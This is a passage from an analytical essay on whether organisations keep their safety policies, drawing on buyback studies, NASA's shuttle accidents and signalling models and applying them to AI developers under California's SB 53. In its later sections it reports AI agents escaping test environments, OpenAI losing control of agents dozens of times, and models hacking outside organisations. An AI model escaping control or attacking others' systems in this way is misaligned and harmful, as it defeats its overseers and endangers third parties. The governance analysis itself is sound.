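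Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied 412 large and medium-sized companies. Between September 1986 and December 1990, these companies adopted 544 buyback plans, compared with 148 in the previous five years. In each of the five years after adopting a plan, companies bought an average of 9% of the shares available under it that year. They had also left an average of 57% of the shares unbought under their own earlier plans.

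Westphal and Zajac expected chief executives to resist buybacks, which reduce the cash under their control. Their index of a chief executive's power over the board included how many directors had joined after the chief executive and whether the chief executive also chaired it. Companies with more powerful chief executives bought back less of the stock they had said they would. So did companies whose directors also sat on the boards of firms that had not fulfilled their own buyback plans, and this effect was larger where the chief executive was powerful. These results held after the researchers controlled for cash flow, debt, size, performance and industry.

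The researchers describe internal politics as a strong predictor, but the effect was small. They estimated that a company whose chief executive was one standard deviation more powerful than average, roughly in the top sixth, bought about 0.4 percentage points less of its plan each year, against an average of 9. The study is better evidence that the gap between plans and purchases follows a pattern than that an investor could have identified in advance which plans would not be carried out. It also can't separate plans that managers never meant to carry out from plans they dropped when they found a better use for the money. Because it compares only companies that had adopted plans, it does not establish whether companies with plans were more likely to buy shares than companies without them.

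The gap between policy and practice could last because investors didn't punish it. Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, examined plans that tied executives' pay to long-term performance, 54% of which had never led to a grant of shares. Announcing a plan could raise a company's share price even if the company didn't use it, and deter reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's power. According to Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008), investors reacted badly to buyback announcements until the mid-1980s, when beliefs about good corporate practice changed and the reaction turned positive. This fits Meyer and Rowan's claim that organisations are rewarded for doing what people currently think is proper.

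The timing of a safety policy may also help predict whether a company will follow it. Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, found that early adopters of the pay plans were more likely to actually use them, while later adopters may have wanted the legitimacy. If safety policies spread in the same way, a company reveals more about its intentions by publishing one before anybody expects it than by publishing one after all its rivals have. But executives had a personal interest in leaving the pay plans unused, and it is less obvious who inside a company gains from an unused safety policy.

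### When ceremony becomes real

In *From Ritual to Reality*, András Tilcsik (2010) studied a government agency in a post-communist country that formally adopted a new budgeting system while its established managers went on allocating money in the old way. To keep up appearances, the managers hired people who could operate the new system on paper and who believed in it. As these recruits grew in number and rose in rank, they overruled the managers, and the agency began to budget as its documents said it did.

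Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) describes an American primary school that officially accepted accountability for results but had long given teachers a good deal of freedom in their classrooms. A new principal took accountability literally and began to monitor how they taught. Practice moved closer to policy, but the teachers found the change bewildering and fought it.

In both cases, people who believed in the policy gained authority over everyday work. The principal had that authority from her first day, but the agency's recruits changed little until they had seniority, so hiring believers was not enough by itself. Someone assessing an AI company's safety policy could ask whether the people who take it most seriously can stop a release. A calm workplace is not a reliable sign that staff follow the policy, since the calm at the school had depended on nobody enforcing the rules.

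Even within one organisation, people may follow some rules strictly and treat others as optional. *Co-Opting Regulation* (Evans and Silbey, 2021) draws on 17 months of observation in a bioscience laboratory. The scientists cared about threats to people's bodies and to the environment, which the safety regulations covered, but also about threats to their experiments and to trust among colleagues. They insisted on consistent compliance with rules that addressed all four threats, but used their own judgment about rules that protected only bodies and the environment. They also made their own rules when something threatened their experiments or their trust in each other and no regulation applied.

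By analogy, AI researchers might be strict about keeping test questions out of a model's training data, because leaked questions would spoil their results, and more flexible about a rule that delays their work to protect strangers. A single verdict on whether a company follows its safety policy would not show this difference.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The most detailed account of sincere drift concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters. Each of these joints had a primary rubber O-ring and a secondary one in case the primary failed. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center oversaw the work.

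In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed how NASA came to approve the launch. She found that people had gradually come to accept warning signs as normal without feeling that they were breaking a rule, and she called this the *normalisation of deviance*.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | In a test, pressure made the joint open slightly instead of tightening | After more tests, they judged that the rings would still seal |
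| November 1981 | Gas had eroded a primary ring on the second shuttle flight | They blamed the putty that protected the rings, and judged that an eroded ring would still seal |
| December 1982 | Tests had suggested that the secondary ring might not seal if the primary failed | They stopped classing the joint as having a backup, and NASA waived its requirement for one |
| February 1984 | Gas had eroded primary rings again, in more than one joint | They accepted erosion up to a depth that a ring had survived in tests |
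| January 1985 | Soot had passed primary rings on the coldest launch so far | They called this undesirable but acceptable |
| April 1985 | A primary ring had failed in a joint near the nozzle, and gas had eroded the secondary ring | NASA imposed a launch constraint and then waived it for each flight, while Thiokol worked on a redesign |

Each round followed roughly the same sequence. Engineers noticed something the design had not predicted and formally recorded it as a risk. They ran tests or calculations, concluded that the risk was acceptable and presented that conclusion at the review before the next flight. The shuttle then flew and came back. After that, the engineers had experience of erosion and could explain it, so the next case worried them less. The limits on erosion came from measurements. Engineers had cut 0.095 inches out of a test ring and found that it still sealed at about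 three times the pressure in the booster. They calculated that gas could erode a ring by 0.090 inches at most. The ring that failed in April 1985 had lost 0.171 inches, but they explained that too and tightened their leak checks.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a very cold night forecast, Thiokol's engineers argued in a telephone conference that NASA should not launch with the rings below 53°F, their temperature on the coldest flight so far. They thought cold rubber would seal more slowly. Managers at Marshall objected that soot had also passed a ring on a launch at 75°F, and that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch. During a short private break that Thiokol requested, a senior manager told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching, over the objections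 of two engineers. The Marshall managers did not tell the top launch officials about the argument.

The engineers had struggled to prove their point because they had compared only the flights with ring damage, some of which had been warm. The presidential commission that investigated the accident looked at all the flights and found damage on all four at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would have been less than half a per cent. Leaving out the undamaged flights hid this pattern. Similarly, counting kept promises without looking at firms that promised nothing doesn't show whether promises are informative.

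Vaughan expected to find managers who knowingly broke safety rules to keep to the schedule, but she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules. The waivers that looked damning to outsiders were an official procedure, with signatures and written reasons, for flying with a known problem. NASA's engineers were expected to support claims with numbers, and by that standard the argument about cold was weak. She thought the pressure to launch mattered, because over the years it had shaped what seemed reasonable, but she did not think managers had weighed seven lives against a delay.

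Vaughan's account fits the years of flight reviews better than it fits the evening before the launch. Six months earlier, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned his managers in writing that a failed joint could cost lives. He later testified that contractors normally had to prove it was safe to fly, but that this time Thiokol had to prove it was not. If the managers noticed that reversal, they were not simply continuing an old habit. Vaughan would reply that Marshall's managers always challenged contractors' data hard and believed they were doing so again.

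The shuttle Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February 2003, killing another seven people. Insulating foam had come off its fuel tank during launch and broken a hole in the wing. The design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, yet the accident board found that tanks had shed foam on more than 80% of the 79 flights with usable pictures. Because the shuttles had always returned, NASA came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the requests.

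The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional causes of the Challenger accident. NASA had created a headquarters safety office after 1986, but the safety staff still got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. This is good evidence that people can know about drift, even from a famous example in their own past, and still not prevent it. It is weaker independent support for Vaughan's theory, because she worked with the board and helped write its comparison of the two accidents.

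### Whether a safety culture can last

Some researchers think that organisations can resist drift for decades. In the 1980s Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley studied air traffic control, electricity supply and naval aircraft carriers, all of which had far fewer serious accidents than their dangers would suggest. They found that leaders put safety first, important tasks had backup, staff trained constantly, and authority passed in an emergency to whoever knew most. On a carrier, even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Researchers in this tradition often tell of a sailor who reported losing a tool on the deck. His commanders diverted the aircraft in the air until the crew found the tool, and the next day they praised him in front of the crew. If sailors expect praise for reporting bad news, warnings are less likely to go unnoticed.

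Charles Perrow doubted that such practices could be enough. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful people are. These technologies have complex interactions, in which small failures affect each other in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling, in which one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Operators need freedom to improvise because the system is complex, but they also need to obey central instructions exactly because it is tightly coupled, and Perrow thought no organisation could fully have both. Karl Weick disagreed in a 1987 article on culture and reliability, arguing that people who have absorbed the same assumptions can act independently and still do what their leaders would want, so a strong culture provides both freedom and control.

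Scott Sagan tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons, and in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he sided mainly with Perrow, although no weapon had exploded by accident. He found a series of near misses, even though the armed forces had ample money, strict discipline and every reason to be careful, which should have made this an easy case for the optimists. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, for instance, a guard at a base in Duluth shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm system, which was meant to improve safety, rang the wrong alarm at a base in Wisconsin, and pilots prepared to take off in aircraft with nuclear weapons before an officer stopped them. Sagan also found that officers concealed errors or blamed subordinates to protect their units' reputations, so a strong culture could make an organisation's reports about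 itself less reliable.

La Porte replied that he and his colleagues had never claimed that culture makes accidents impossible. They had asked how some organisations perform much better than anyone would expect. Near misses do not easily settle the argument, because optimists can point out that somebody caught the error, while pessimists can reply that it nearly went uncaught. The optimists also chose organisations with good records for their early studies, so an organisation with the same habits and worse luck would not have been in the sample.

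The American navy's submarines may be better evidence for the optimists. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the navy introduced SUBSAFE, a programme that requires documentary proof that the parts keeping the sea out are sound. The navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since. The Columbia board held the programme up as an example to NASA. But SUBSAFE inspectors can refuse to certify a submarine, so shared beliefs alone can't explain the programme's record. The record also doesn't refute Perrow, who was talking about a limited class of technologies.

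The two sides disagree less than they seem to about whether an organisation's descriptions of its safety practice predict its conduct. Perrow doubted that precautions were enough to prevent accidents, so he could accept an organisation's description of its precautions as accurate and still expect an accident. Sagan's evidence of concealment bears more directly on whether to believe such descriptions.

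### Telling the mechanisms apart from outside

An investigator could start by finding out who knew that practice departed from policy. At NASA, engineers presented the O-ring damage at one flight review after another, and most of the people who knew about it thought the official process had dealt with it. When a policy is for show, the people who make decisions know they aren't using it, but the staff who publish it may not know this. So the investigator has to establish whether managers thought the policy forbade what they were doing, as well as whether they knew about the danger. That may require testimony from insiders, who may misremember or have reasons to mislead.

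Internal records can help an investigator. If a company tells the public that a review decides each release, but its internal schedules fix the dates before the review begins, the policy is probably for show. In a case of drift, the internal documents and public statements may agree because the company believes its own claims, though their numbers don't always match. For the presidential commission, the physicist Richard Feynman collected estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, much closer to the engineers' figure. If a policy is carried out but doesn't work, the records and claims will match, so the investigator should look for data on whether the precautions reduce harm.

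Changes to an organisation's limits are often easier to see than its internal records. People who are drifting from a limit loosen it soon after something exceeds it, and give a technical reason each time. AI developers have rewritten some of their thresholds. Nobody needs to loosen a limit that isn't used, so these changes may mean that someone inside was taking the thresholds seriously enough to find them inconvenient. They may also mean that the developers learned something, since a first guess at a dangerous level of capability is unlikely to be right. If they were only learning, some of the changes should make the limits stricter. If each change were equally likely to loosen or tighten a limit, the chance of ten independent changes all loosening limits would be about one in a thousand.

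The two mechanisms also lead to different forecasts. A company with a policy for show will probably keep behaving as it does now until someone with authority starts enforcing the policy. A company that is drifting will take larger risks over time, and each release that turns out well will make its record look better. NASA's shuttles, for example, had made 24 flights without losing a crew before the Challenger accident.

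## The view that statements are informative when breaking them is costly

An outsider cannot tell a policy for show from a drifting one without knowing what managers believe. Economists who study signalling try to do without that knowledge. They assume a company will say whatever suits it, and look at what a careless company would lose by making the same claims as a careful one.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

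Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard analysis of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the receiver makes a decision that affects them both. The sender can say anything without penalty.

Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants the restrictions to match the danger, so that a model at 0.8 gets restrictions of 0.8. The developer also wants tighter restrictions on more dangerous models, but always 0.1 looser than the regulator does. If the regulator believed exact figures, the developer would understate the danger, so the regulator can't believe them.

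A rough report can still be credible. Suppose the developer calls a model "mild" if its danger is below 0.7 and "severe" otherwise. The regulator sets restrictions equal to the average danger in each group, which is 0.35 for mild models and 0.85 for severe ones. A developer whose model has a danger of 0.8 would like restrictions of 0.7. It truthfully calls the model severe because 0.85 is closer to 0.7 than 0.35 is.

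The more the two sides' interests diverge, the less the developer can credibly communicate. In this example, once the developer wants restrictions at least 0.25 looser than the regulator does, it would call every model mild and the regulator would ignore it. Statements that carry no penalty for lying can therefore be informative between parties who want nearly the same thing. AI developers don't want a catastrophe any more than regulators do, but they collect the profits from a release while other people bear much of the risk, so the two sides' interests may well be too far apart for such statements to be much use.

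Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how a statement or an action can be informative even when interests conflict. Suppose able workers are worth 2 to an employer and other workers 1, but employers can't tell them apart. A college course teaches nothing useful, and the effort it takes is as bad for able workers as losing 0.75 in pay, and for other workers as losing 1.5. If employers pay graduates 2 and everyone else 1, the course raises anyone's pay by 1, so only able workers take it, and employers are right to assume that graduates are able. If the effort were as bad as losing 0.75 for all workers, they would all take the course and employers would learn nothing from it.

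Expense alone doesn't make a safety statement credible, because a careless company may be able to produce a long system card for the same money as a careful one. A promise can distinguish the two companies if it is a small burden for a company that intends to keep it and a large burden for one that does not.

### When a company has reason to keep its promise

Suppose a company has promised to let outsiders test every model before release, and its latest model is late. Skipping the tests would gain it an amount *G*. If it skips them, there is a probability *p* that outsiders detect the breach, and the company then loses an amount *L* in fines, lawsuits and lost business. On average, breaking the promise is worth *G* − *pL*. A company that cares only about money will therefore keep its promise if

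*p* × *L* > *G*.

If a company would gain $40 million by skipping the tests and lose $100 million if caught, and the chance of detection is 60%, the expected loss is $60 million, so the company runs the tests. It would skip them if the chance of detection fell below 40%.

Vague wording lowers that chance, because outsiders have to learn what the company did and then show that it broke the promise. If the company promised two weeks of testing by an outside laboratory, anyone who learns that there was none can show a breach. Suppose instead that it promised "appropriate external input" and could convince people half the time that it had kept that promise. The chance of detection then falls from 60% to 30% and the expected loss to $30 million, so the company skips the tests.

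In February 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model lacked that ability. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The two sides disagreed mainly about what OpenAI had promised.

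Even if some companies have reason to keep a promise, it is informative only if careless companies would rather not make it. Suppose two companies would each attract $50 million in extra business by promising to run the tests. One would gain $40 million by skipping them, and the other, which is in more of a hurry, would gain $80 million. The table shows what each company could expect from each option.

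| Option | Company that gains $40m by skipping | Company that gains $80m by skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Promise nothing and skip the tests | $40m | $80m |
| Promise the tests and run them | $50m | $50m |
| Promise precisely and skip them | $30m | $70m |
| Promise vaguely and skip them | $60m | $100m |

If the companies can make only precise promises, the first does best by promising the tests and running them, and the second by staying silent. Customers can then tell the companies apart. If customers don't distinguish vague promises from precise ones, a vague promise attracts just as much business, so both companies make one and skip the tests. If customers gave vague promises less weight, the first company would have a reason to be precise.

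The gain from breaking a promise also changes after the company has made it. A rival's release could raise the gain from $40 million to $80 million, so the promise would be least reliable when competition was most intense.

### What California's law makes costly

Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, AI developers can be fined for breaking their own safety policies. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten subjects, including how they set danger thresholds, use outside assessors and manage risks from using models internally. The law sets no minimum standard for most of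 the framework's content.

When one of these developers releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments under its framework, along with the results. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statements are reasonable and made in good faith.

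The penalty for breaking these rules depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million and added the exception for good faith.

A developer can also change its framework. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the justification, and the version on the company's website can be up to a month out of date. A company can therefore rewrite a promise instead of keeping or breaking it, as developers have done with pledges to pause. In the example, the $60 million the company expects to lose by breaking its promise would not make it run the tests if dropping the promise would cost only $5 million in embarrassment. SB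 53 therefore does more to make a framework describe a company's current rules reliably than to make those rules last.

The chance of detection depends heavily on what the company itself reports. Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, and must regularly send it summaries of their assessments of internal use, but the public has no right to see either. The law protects whistleblowers only if their job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. An engineer on a product team who noticed that her company had skipped a test would have to rely on older, more general employment law.

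### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. The allegation concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published in May as the framework that SB 53 requires. OpenAI names four risk categories in it and defines capability tiers for three of them.

| Risk | Tiers | A model in the highest tier could, for example |
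|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 1 to 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 1 to 3 | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Loss of control | 1 to 3, mostly "exploratory" | Evade human control in ways that monitoring can't reliably detect |
| Harmful manipulation | None yet | Not defined |

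OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of their system cards gave a tier for any category, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices matched legal requirements. It had evaluated these models under the Preparedness Framework and placed Astra in its highest category for cyber risk. The Midas Project objected that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, although OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment in July.

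This remains an allegation, and both sides can find support in the text. OpenAI wrote that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, and that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches, so a reader would reasonably expect each release to include a result for loss of control. But OpenAI also wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and it did not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. Forlini goes further than the document in summarising it as a promise of a tier in all four categories.

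OpenAI's defence is better for biological weapons than for loss of control. The second tier for biological weapons closely resembles the "High" threshold in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could argue that it had published the same assessment under another name. It can't easily say this about loss of control. If it assessed that risk under its framework, SB 53 required it to summarise the result. If it didn't, its defence probably depends on whether "where appropriate and practicable" allowed it to skip the assessment.

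California has since sued OpenAI, but over dangerous testing and deceptive promises about safety rather than missing tiers, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, subpoenaed the company in the autumn and filed the suit on 16 November. His claims are for unfair competition and public nuisance, and he is seeking penalties under the unfair competition law rather than the fines that SB 53 provides.

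Even if a court upheld the Midas Project's allegation, the fine would probably be small for a company of OpenAI's size. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, the maximum fine for one violation, in about seven and a half minutes, and $3 million, the maximum for three, in less than 25 minutes. Annual revenue doesn't measure what a company gains from one release or from leaving out one assessment. But if keeping a promise delayed a release and cost OpenAI a thousandth of a week's revenue, it would lose about $1.3 million, which is more than the maximum fine for one violation. A larger fine would deter less if the promise were too vague for anyone to prove a breach.

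### Lawsuits over false safety claims

Consumer-protection law covers statements made outside any framework. Bonta's office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that, while OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. A court can test such statements about current practice more easily than a claim that safety is a priority.

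OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants remedies including penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. No court had ruled on the claims when the article appeared. The total might be trivial if a court counted each misleading statement as one violation, but it would be $2.5 billion for each defendant if the court counted a million misled customers separately.

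California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. This could deter a company more reliably than a fixed fine, because the amount grows with the gain. But a company that has to repay its gain only when caught still profits on average, unless it is certain to be caught or faces an additional penalty.

Other plaintiffs have made similar claims. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. Four organisations have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want a court order that would change the companies' conduct, so a developer could lose some freedom in how it develops models.

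Securities law may make a company liable for much larger sums. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering in November 2026, the largest offering on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In the United States, buyers in a public offering can sue over materially false statements in the prospectus, generally without proving that the company meant to deceive them. If a false safety claim in Anthropic's prospectus caused the shares it sold to lose 1% of their offering value, the buyers would lose about $810 million, or 810 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation.

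But securities law protects investors, not the public. If a company quietly skips a safety test and makes more money as a result, its shareholders may have no loss to sue over. They would also struggle to sue over a promise that the company meant when it sold the shares but abandoned a year later. And since lawyers write prospectuses to avoid liability, a company may claim less about its precautions there than in a blog post. An investor could compare the two to learn which claims the company was willing to risk being sued over.

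### Audits, embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Penalties don't deter breaches that nobody discovers. OpenAI says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI later told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* says AI companies have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. A company that doesn't know its agents have escaped can sincerely claim to be monitoring them, and a larger fine would help only by giving it a reason to look harder.

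Audits are meant to make it more likely that broken statements are discovered. Illinois lawmakers have turned to mandatory audits, and some members of Congress have proposed that developers of the most powerful models submit them for independent security audits. Audits that cover only compliance would still miss means-ends decoupling, in which an organisation follows its stated practices but they don't achieve their purpose.

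An evaluator embedded in the company could see more. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later suggested requiring evaluators with "employee-like access" by law. Anthropic has also contracted METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. This review gave outsiders information that normally only insiders have, but it measured how fast Anthropic was developing AI rather than whether it was keeping its safety promises. Evaluators will be more useful to outsiders if they can publish their findings without the company's permission.

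Embedded evaluators also can't make a vague promise precise. Suppose that, in the example, they raise the chance that outsiders learn about the skipped tests from 60% to 90%. With vague wording, the chance of proving a breach is then 45% and the expected loss is $45 million, so the company with $40 million to gain would run its tests. The company with $80 million to gain would still do best by making the vague promise and skipping them.

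The White House accord that AI executives signed on 29 September 2026 has no fines or other legal means of enforcement. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Amodei and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hold their companies voluntarily to "robust internal controls", CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On its own, the accord is close to cheap talk, and since the largest American developers all signed it, it does little to distinguish them. But breaking a voluntary promise can become costly once a company makes factual claims about keeping it. If a company told customers that it was following the accord when it was not, a state could sue it for misleading them.

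### Whether reputation is enough

Companies deal with the same customers, recruits and officials year after year, so it may be a mistake to concentrate on fines and lawsuits. If being caught in a broken promise would cost a company $10 million of profit every year from then on, and it discounts future profits at 10% a year, the loss is worth $100 million today, which is as large as the loss in the example even without a fine. On this argument, SB 53's small penalty matters less than the publicity that would come with it.

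Reputation probably has some effect. On 16 September 2026, for example, OpenAI promised to disclose misbehaviour by its models even when unsure of its significance. SB 53 does not require such broad disclosure, but OpenAI was already facing public anger and official scrutiny, so the promise doesn't clearly show what reputation would achieve by itself.

The main difficulty with this view is that a company's fortunes often depend on people it doesn't endanger. A business that buys access to a model cares whether the model works, but may not mind much if the developer tested it carelessly and agents broke into somebody else's computers. Investors can also be indifferent, as they were when companies announced share buybacks and bought few shares. Anthropic completed its record share offering less than four months after disclosing that its models had hacked three organisations. The offering might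 have raised more without the incidents, and investors may have given Anthropic credit for disclosing them, but the damage to its reputation didn't keep buyers away.

A company's concern for its reputation also depends on expecting to be in business for a long time on similar terms. If its managers think the next model will decide who dominates the industry, they may accept a bad reputation in exchange for winning. They would be most tempted to break a safety promise when outsiders most needed them to keep it.

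### Whether penalties lead companies to promise less

SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its own rules, so a developer can reduce its risk by writing weaker ones. According to Fortune, Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, has described the law as setting a low floor because developers choose their own plans and may change them. OpenAI now keeps one document for its legal obligations and another that includes practices beyond them. One would expect a company worried about being sued to use phrases such as "where appropriate and practicable". But the Preparedness Framework was ambiguous before SB 53 took effect, so the law can't be the only reason developers write vaguely.

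Supporters of penalties can reply that a modest promise a company keeps is more useful to outsiders than an ambitious one it ignores. If developers delete commitments because those commitments have become enforceable, they also reveal which ones they were unsure of keeping. This argument holds only if people notice the deletion and think worse of the company for it. Critics who attack every broken promise but ignore companies that promised nothing make silence more attractive. They could instead publicly compare all developers, giving some credit for a precise promise and more for keeping it.

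Lawmakers could also stop developers from making their statements vaguer by setting minimum requirements. They might require developers to publish a result for loss of control with every major release. This would probably improve conduct more than another voluntary promise. But publishing the result would no longer distinguish careful developers from others, so outsiders would have to look at what each developer did beyond the minimum.

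In August 2026 OpenAI called on California to amend SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Asking for costly rules could be a signal in Spence's sense if careful companies can comply more cheaply than careless ones. But large companies can also afford compliance more easily than small ones. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Fortune, 2026), and a smaller rival might not survive the same expense. OpenAI's request is therefore hard to interpret, because a large company that wanted to burden its competitors would also have reason to make it.

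## Evidence from other industries on whether safety claims track safer conduct

People who hold the three views should expect different things of a firm that claims to be careful.

| View | Conduct before the claim | Change after the claim | Effect of outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | No better than other firms', because ideals run ahead of practice | Gradual improvement, if people press the firm to live up to its words | Helpful, because they publicise the gap, but not essential |
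| Decoupling | Unrelated to the claim, or worse if the firm has more to cover up | Little or none, or a decline if the claim relieves pressure | Firms do more of what inspectors check, though harm may not fall |
| Costly signals | Better, if careless firms find the claim too expensive | Improvement only if breaking the claim is costly | Essential where outsiders can't detect a breach themselves |

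Claims that nobody checks or enforces are the best test of these competing views. If talk helps make organisations what they are, such a claim should still lead to some improvement. Economists who study signalling would expect none, and Brunsson would not be surprised if the firm got worse. Audited claims are a weaker test, because almost everyone expects a firm to pay some attention to what its auditors look at. Researchers have studied the American chemical industry closely because its manufacturers made an unaudited claim for about fifteen years while the government collected figures on their pollution.

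### How researchers test a claim

The simplest test compares firms that make a claim with firms that don't. Suppose an industry has 100 plants of equal size. Forty are well run and have 2 injuries a year per 100 workers, while the other 60 have 6. A new safety programme changes nothing at any plant, but it appeals more to the well-run ones, so 30 of those join and only 10 of the others do.

| | Well-run plants | Other plants | Average injuries per 100 workers |
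|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 30 | 10 | 3.0 |
| Non-members | 10 | 50 | 5.3 |

Plants in the programme have 44% fewer injuries than other plants, although the programme itself prevented none. A customer looking for a safe supplier would still be right to prefer members, but a regulator who made every plant join would not reduce injuries.

Following the members over time would avoid this mistake, because no plant's injuries changed after it joined. But before-and-after comparisons can also mislead. If better equipment cut injuries by 10% at every plant in the industry, members would improve by 10% too, and researchers might wrongly credit the programme. Firms may also join after an unusually bad year, and a better year usually follows a very bad one whatever the firm does.

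Researchers therefore often compare the change among members with the change among non-members over the same years. This comparison fails if the firms that joined would have improved at a different rate without joining. Some researchers match each member with a non-member of similar size and type, but they can match only on characteristics they have data for. Others look for an *instrument*, something that makes a firm more likely to join but doesn't otherwise affect its safety. If firms that join because of the instrument become safer, the programme is probably the reason.

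### Responsible Care and pollution

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American industry's trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices (King and Lenox, 2000, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*). The codes listed things firms should do but set no levels for them to reach. A firm had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but it could do so by redesigning a chemical process or by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. When King and Lenox wrote, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the programme's requirements.

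The programme required members to make their health, safety and environmental policies public. To test this, a campaign group, the Public Interest Research Group, telephoned 192 of their facilities in 1992 with nine questions about those policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and 17% of those answered every question, or about one in ten of the facilities called. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by other companies in the industry. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of facilities were willing and able to share the information.

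King and Lenox examined members' emissions. They followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxics Release Inventory, a government database in which factories report their own releases of listed chemicals. They weighted releases by toxicity, estimated what each facility would normally emit given its size and products, and scored it on the difference between its actual and expected emissions.

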